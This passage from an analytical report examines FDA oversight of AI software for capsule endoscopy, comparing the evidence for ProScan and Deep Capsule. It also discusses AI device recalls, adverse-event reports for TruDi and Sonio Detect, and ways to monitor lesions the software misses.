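The order requires a study of newly enrolled patients to fill the gaps. The study must compare assisted with unassisted reading and give results by lesion, image and patient, both before and after the physician's input. It must also test the function that recognises organs. For lesions, the FDA asks for a free-response analysis where applicable, which would plot the share of lesions ProScan marks against the number of false marks.

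The FDA issued its original order in December 2023 and corrected it a year later to clarify the requirement for this study. The company then had 30 days to submit a protocol, and the FDA expected to approve one within 60. Enrolment must start within six months of approval, reach half within 18 months and finish within 24. If the FDA approved the protocol on schedule in February 2025, the deadline for full enrolment is February 2027, more than three years after ProScan's authorisation. The final report is due three months after the last patient's follow-up, and the company must then update the label.

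The FDA can enforce this timetable, because missing it may make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", the legal terms for a product that a company is not allowed to sell. Meanwhile, clinics have been able to buy the software without knowing how many lesions its algorithm finds on its own.

### Deep Capsule, a later device in the class

Deep Capsule, from the Portuguese company DigestAID, received 510(k) clearance in March 2026 with ProScan as its predicate. It marks suspected lesions and shows the marked frames in a gallery beside the video. The FDA took 372 days to review the application, longer than the 242 days for ProScan's De Novo request, although 510(k) is the lighter route. Innolitics reproduces the clearance letter and summary, which allow a comparison of the evidence for the two devices.

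| Evidence in the FDA summary | ProScan | Deep Capsule |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone, patients from the development collection | 218 patients | 272 patients |
| Algorithm alone, patients from new hospitals | No results | 330 patients |
| Physicians with the software, new hospitals | 133 patients, 7 centres | The same 330 patients, 7 centres |
| Algorithm's sensitivity per lesion | Left to the study after sale | No separate result |
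| Special study after sale | Required | None |

The later device had more evidence before sale, and its expert board, unlike ARTIC's, was independent of the readers. The summary still does not report the device's per-lesion sensitivity. It mentions an additional lesion-level analysis, but the section labeled "image-level (lesion-level)" counts only images, so the figures do not show whether the software ever missed a lesion in every frame where it appeared.

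The summary also does not compare Deep Capsule with ProScan on the same recordings, so a hospital choosing between them cannot tell from the clearance which one misses fewer lesions. Substantial equivalence meant a similar purpose and technology, plus an acceptable result compared with ordinary reading.

In the clinical study, physicians at the patients' own hospitals first read the recordings in the usual way. Other physicians, who did not have the patients' clinical details, then read them with Deep Capsule, reviewing both the video and the software's report. The expert board judged 290 patients abnormal and 40 normal.

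| | Standard reading | Reading with Deep Capsule | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal patients identified, of 290 | 221 (76.2%) | 282 (97.2%) | 290 (100%) |
| Normal patients cleared, of 40 | 10 (25%) | 5 (12.5%) | 0 |

The algorithm flagged at least one frame in all 330 patients, which explains the last column. It marked about 2,460 frames per examination, roughly 1,800 of them normal. (The summary attributes these marks to AI-aided reading, but physicians can hardly have marked 813,203 frames.) With so many false marks, its patient-level sensitivity of 100% is uninformative.

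The summary is inconsistent about one figure in the table. Its closing table lists 30 normal patients cleared by standard reading, but two earlier tables and the results for each hospital all imply 10. The closing table probably has the number cleared (10) and the number wrongly judged abnormal (30) reversed.

Standard readers called 76.1% of all patients abnormal and found 76.2% of the abnormal ones, so as a group they did no better than picking the same number of patients at random. Readers using Deep Capsule called 96.1% abnormal and found 97.2% of the abnormal ones, which is only slightly better than chance. The rise in sensitivity alone makes the software look far more discriminating than it does when the share of all patients called abnormal is also considered.

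Much of this oddity comes from one Brazilian hospital, which supplied 23 of the 40 normal patients. Both groups of readers called 22 of those 23 abnormal, possibly because they counted minor findings that the board considered irrelevant. At the other hospitals, standard readers identified 9 of the 17 normal patients as normal, and readers with Deep Capsule identified 4. All 118 patients from the American hospital were abnormal, so the study has no data on false alarms in the United States, where the FDA was authorising the product.

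The main measure of success was diagnostic yield, and Deep Capsule passed easily, with 96.1% against 76.1%. Its yield was also higher than the expert board's 87.9%, which is possible only because false alarms count towards yield. A physician who called every patient abnormal would therefore have had the highest yield in this study. False alarms did not affect the comparison in ARTIC, because neither group of readers reported a lesion in a normal patient.

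Readers using Deep Capsule missed eight abnormal patients, all at one Portuguese hospital, where they found 66 of 74 (89.2%). Readers at the other six hospitals missed none of 216. The summary still reports no clinically meaningful loss of performance between sites.

The summary draws a similar conclusion about the algorithm's standalone test, where image-level sensitivity was 92.1% overall. Sensitivity was 70% to 73% for the few patients with familial or other polyposis, and 50% for the one patient with a neuroendocrine tumour. Specificity was 97.7% on one PillCam model and 54.5% on another. For patients with known Crohn's disease, the summary reports a sensitivity of 98.5%, but the counts in the same row give 69.9%. The reported figure seems to have come from the row above. These groups are too small to establish how the software performs on tumours. But a regulator or hospital that read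 only the conclusions would miss all of these differences, which shows why the special controls require the tables as well.

Deep Capsule avoids one of ProScan's risks because it does not sort images by organ. But the study analysed about 12,700 images per examination, which is close to the number in a small-bowel video and far below the 50,000 in a full recording. A person or other software may have selected the small-bowel images first. If so, that step determined which images Deep Capsule analysed, and the summary does not assess it.

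The summary also gives no reading times, although the software's stated purpose is to save time. It reports only that the reduction in reading time was significant. DigestAID will monitor the product through routine activities, with no study like the one required of ProScan.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The FDA's main document on AI devices in general is a January 2025 draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage a device over its lifetime. In *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the agency's device centre put the final version in its second tier of priorities, and it had not finished it a year later. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA moved the guidance to the top tier on 1 October 2026 and aims to finalise it within 12 months.

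FDA guidance is a set of recommendations, and a manufacturer may take a different approach if it can justify it. The special controls for capsule software are part of a regulation and already bind every product in the class. A capsule manufacturer therefore faces firmer rules on separate test sites than the unfinished general guidance could impose.

The FDA has finalized its guidance on changes to AI software after sale. In the original application, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that describes future changes and the tests each must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates the final guidance to 18 August 2025 and an initial version to December 2024. Broader guidance on such plans for all medical devices was among the FDA's top priorities for fiscal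 2026.

These plans could help when, for example, a new capsule camera is introduced, because the manufacturer could retrain the gate without waiting a year for another clearance. The safety of the change would depend on the tests in the plan. The hypothetical gate from the section on test sets lost 29 lesions, including 14 erosions and 10 tumours. Suppose an update halves the loss of erosions to 7 but raises the loss of tumours to 13. The total falls from 29 to 25, so the update passes a test that only checks that the total hasn't risen, even though three more patients have a hidden tumour. A plan for a gate needs a separate limit for each dangerous type of lesion, and enough recordings to check each limit.

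The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August on generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing among fixed categories. According to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The paper does not propose rules for image classifiers, but the FDA has already made a similar trade-off with ProScan.

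### What 182 recalls can show

A software recall is often a correction or an update rather than the removal of a product from the market. In a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale universities examined recalls of FDA-authorised AI devices. According to Tuoi Tre News, they linked 60 of these devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came less than a year after authorisation. They put this at about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

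The 182 recalls involved 60 devices, an average of three each, so a few products with repeated problems may account for many of the recalls. The 60 devices are only about 4% of the 1,357 that the FDA had authorised by early 2026, though the share was presumably higher when the researchers counted.

The early timing of the recalls is the most worrying result, since it suggests that more testing before sale might have caught problems that reached patients. But the timing may partly reflect how new AI devices are, as half of them had reached the market since 2022. If the chance of a recall is the same every year, a device on sale for two years will have half of its recalls in the first year, while one on sale for ten years will have only a tenth. A comparison of early recalls is therefore fair only if both groups of devices have been on sale for the same length of time.

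A recall of a device that contains AI also does not imply that the AI failed, since the cause could be a cable, a display or a battery. Undetected failures matter more for gates. A company can recall a product only for a fault it knows about, so a lack of recalls is weak evidence that a gate is safe. Researchers found the tumours that TOP100 readers in Sheffield missed only because they had a full reading of every recording for comparison.

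### TruDi and Sonio Detect

Reports of adverse events and malfunctions have similar limits, as two products in the Reuters investigation show. The TruDi Navigation System helps surgeons keep track of their instruments during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021, about three years after the device went on sale. The FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards.

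At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to those reports. Most of the reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One patient leaked fluid from around the brain, a surgeon punctured another's skull base, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients sued, and one suit alleges that the company accepted a goal of 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

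Acclarent denies the claims in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when an adverse event happened. It said there was no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI had caused any alleged injury.

Even so, reports rose about ninefold, from fewer than three a year (eight in about three years) to 25 a year (100 in about four years). But these rates don't account for the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the risk to each patient would not have changed. It is also unclear whether the AI caused the alleged error. Acclarent described the machine learning as identifying parts of the patient's anatomy and calculating a path between two points. An error in the position of an instrument could come from that software or from the tracking equipment, which TruDi had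 before it had AI.

Sonio Detect more closely resembles the gates in this report. It labels structures in ultrasound images of a fetus, and AuntMinnie's *FDA clears second version of Sonio Detect* describes a version that also extracts the standard views from video clips. In June 2025 the FDA received a report that the algorithm "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts". The report contained no claim that anyone had been harmed. Samsung Medison, which owns Sonio, replied that the report indicated no safety issue and that the FDA had not requested any action.

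Both sides could be right. The second version has a sensitivity of 93.7% for views from the second and third trimesters, so it misses about 6 in 100 even when it works as designed. A person who sees a few wrong labels cannot tell whether the software is faulty or making its usual errors. They would need the error rate over many scans, which a single report does not contain.

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Only about 115 (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, omit trade secrets and cannot by themselves establish blame. Several may describe one incident, and they can also overstate the number of misses. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, and concluded that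 the device had missed only one. Medtronic made this judgement itself and declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case.

### Why a silent miss rarely produces a report

When a capsule gate removes every frame of a tumour, the physician sees a normal result, with no sign of the error. By contrast, a surgeon who damages an artery knows at once that something has gone wrong, and a sonographer can see a wrong label on the screen.

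Before anyone can report the miss to the FDA, the tumour has to be found in some other way, perhaps months later. Somebody then has to reopen the old recording, find the tumour there, realise that the software had removed those frames, and consider the miss worth reporting. ProScan's label warns that a negative result does not exclude disease, so a doctor may see the miss as a known limitation, or as the first reader's mistake.

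Suppose a gate hides 200 lesions. Half are found within two years, and someone reviews the recording in a fifth of those cases. Half of these reviewers recognise the software's part in the miss, and a tenth of those file a report. The expected number of reports is 200 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1. The fractions are guesses, but any plausible set leaves most misses unreported. Better reporting forms would raise only the last fraction.

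### How monitoring could find the misses

Monitoring has to look for misses instead of waiting for complaints. The most direct method is the audit described earlier, in which physicians reread a random sample of full recordings. An audit produces results within weeks but covers few patients.

Follow-up linkage covers all of them. The hospital matches each negative capsule result with the patient's later endoscopies, operations and cancer registry entries, much as the MASAI researchers counted cancers that appeared between screenings. When a lesion turns up, a reviewer opens the original recording to find out why it was missed. The capsule may never have photographed the lesion, the gate may have removed the frames that showed it, or the reader may have overlooked it in frames that the gate kept. Only the second case counts as a failure of the gate. To tell these cases apart, the clinic has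 to keep the full recording, a list of the frames shown to the reader, and the software's version and settings.

A single hospital will seldom see a pattern this way. If a gate hides a tumour in one examination in 200 and a hospital performs 300 examinations a year, it hides one or two tumours a year there. If 60% of them are diagnosed within two years, the hospital learns of about one for each year of use, which looks like bad luck. A hundred such hospitals would together learn of about 90. Because they all run the same network, their cases should be counted together, and the manufacturer or a national registry is better placed to do this than any clinic. However, linking examinations to later diagnoses is slow, and a tumour diagnosed two years later may not have been visible at the time of the examination.

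Drift in the software's output can appear sooner. A clinic can track how many frames the software marks or removes per patient and compare the figure across months, cameras and software versions. The number of marked frames is more informative than the share of patients flagged. Deep Capsule flagged every patient in its clinical study, so that share could not have risen and would fall only after a drastic failure.

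The share of frames that software marks can barely change despite a serious loss of sensitivity. In the Deep Capsule study, the software marked 19.5% of all frames, but correctly marked lesion frames made up only 5.2% of all frames. If a new camera caused the software to miss a fifth of those lesion frames, the share marked would fall by only about one percentage point. Suppose the share varies between patients with a standard deviation of 10 points. A clinic would then need about 800 patients before the fall exceeded three standard errors. A change in the mix of patients could easily produce a fall of that size, and extra false alarms from the same camera could cancel it. Monitoring the share marked is an easy way to detect large changes, but a steady share doesn't show that sensitivity is unchanged.

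The FDA's paper on generative AI suggests two further methods, according to Mintz: repeating the original tests at intervals, and having clinicians review a sample of cases. Repeating the original tests on a locked classifier checks no more than a self-test would, so the manufacturer also needs to test it on recent recordings from the clinics that use the device. Clinicians can check a gate by reviewing a sample only if the sample includes frames the gate removed.

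ProScan's required study will do much of this once, with newly enrolled patients and an unassisted reading for comparison. It could reveal misses that no user would report. Deep Capsule has no such study ahead of it. Unless hospitals or the manufacturer choose to reread recordings or follow up negative results, evidence of its misses will depend largely on someone noticing one by chance.
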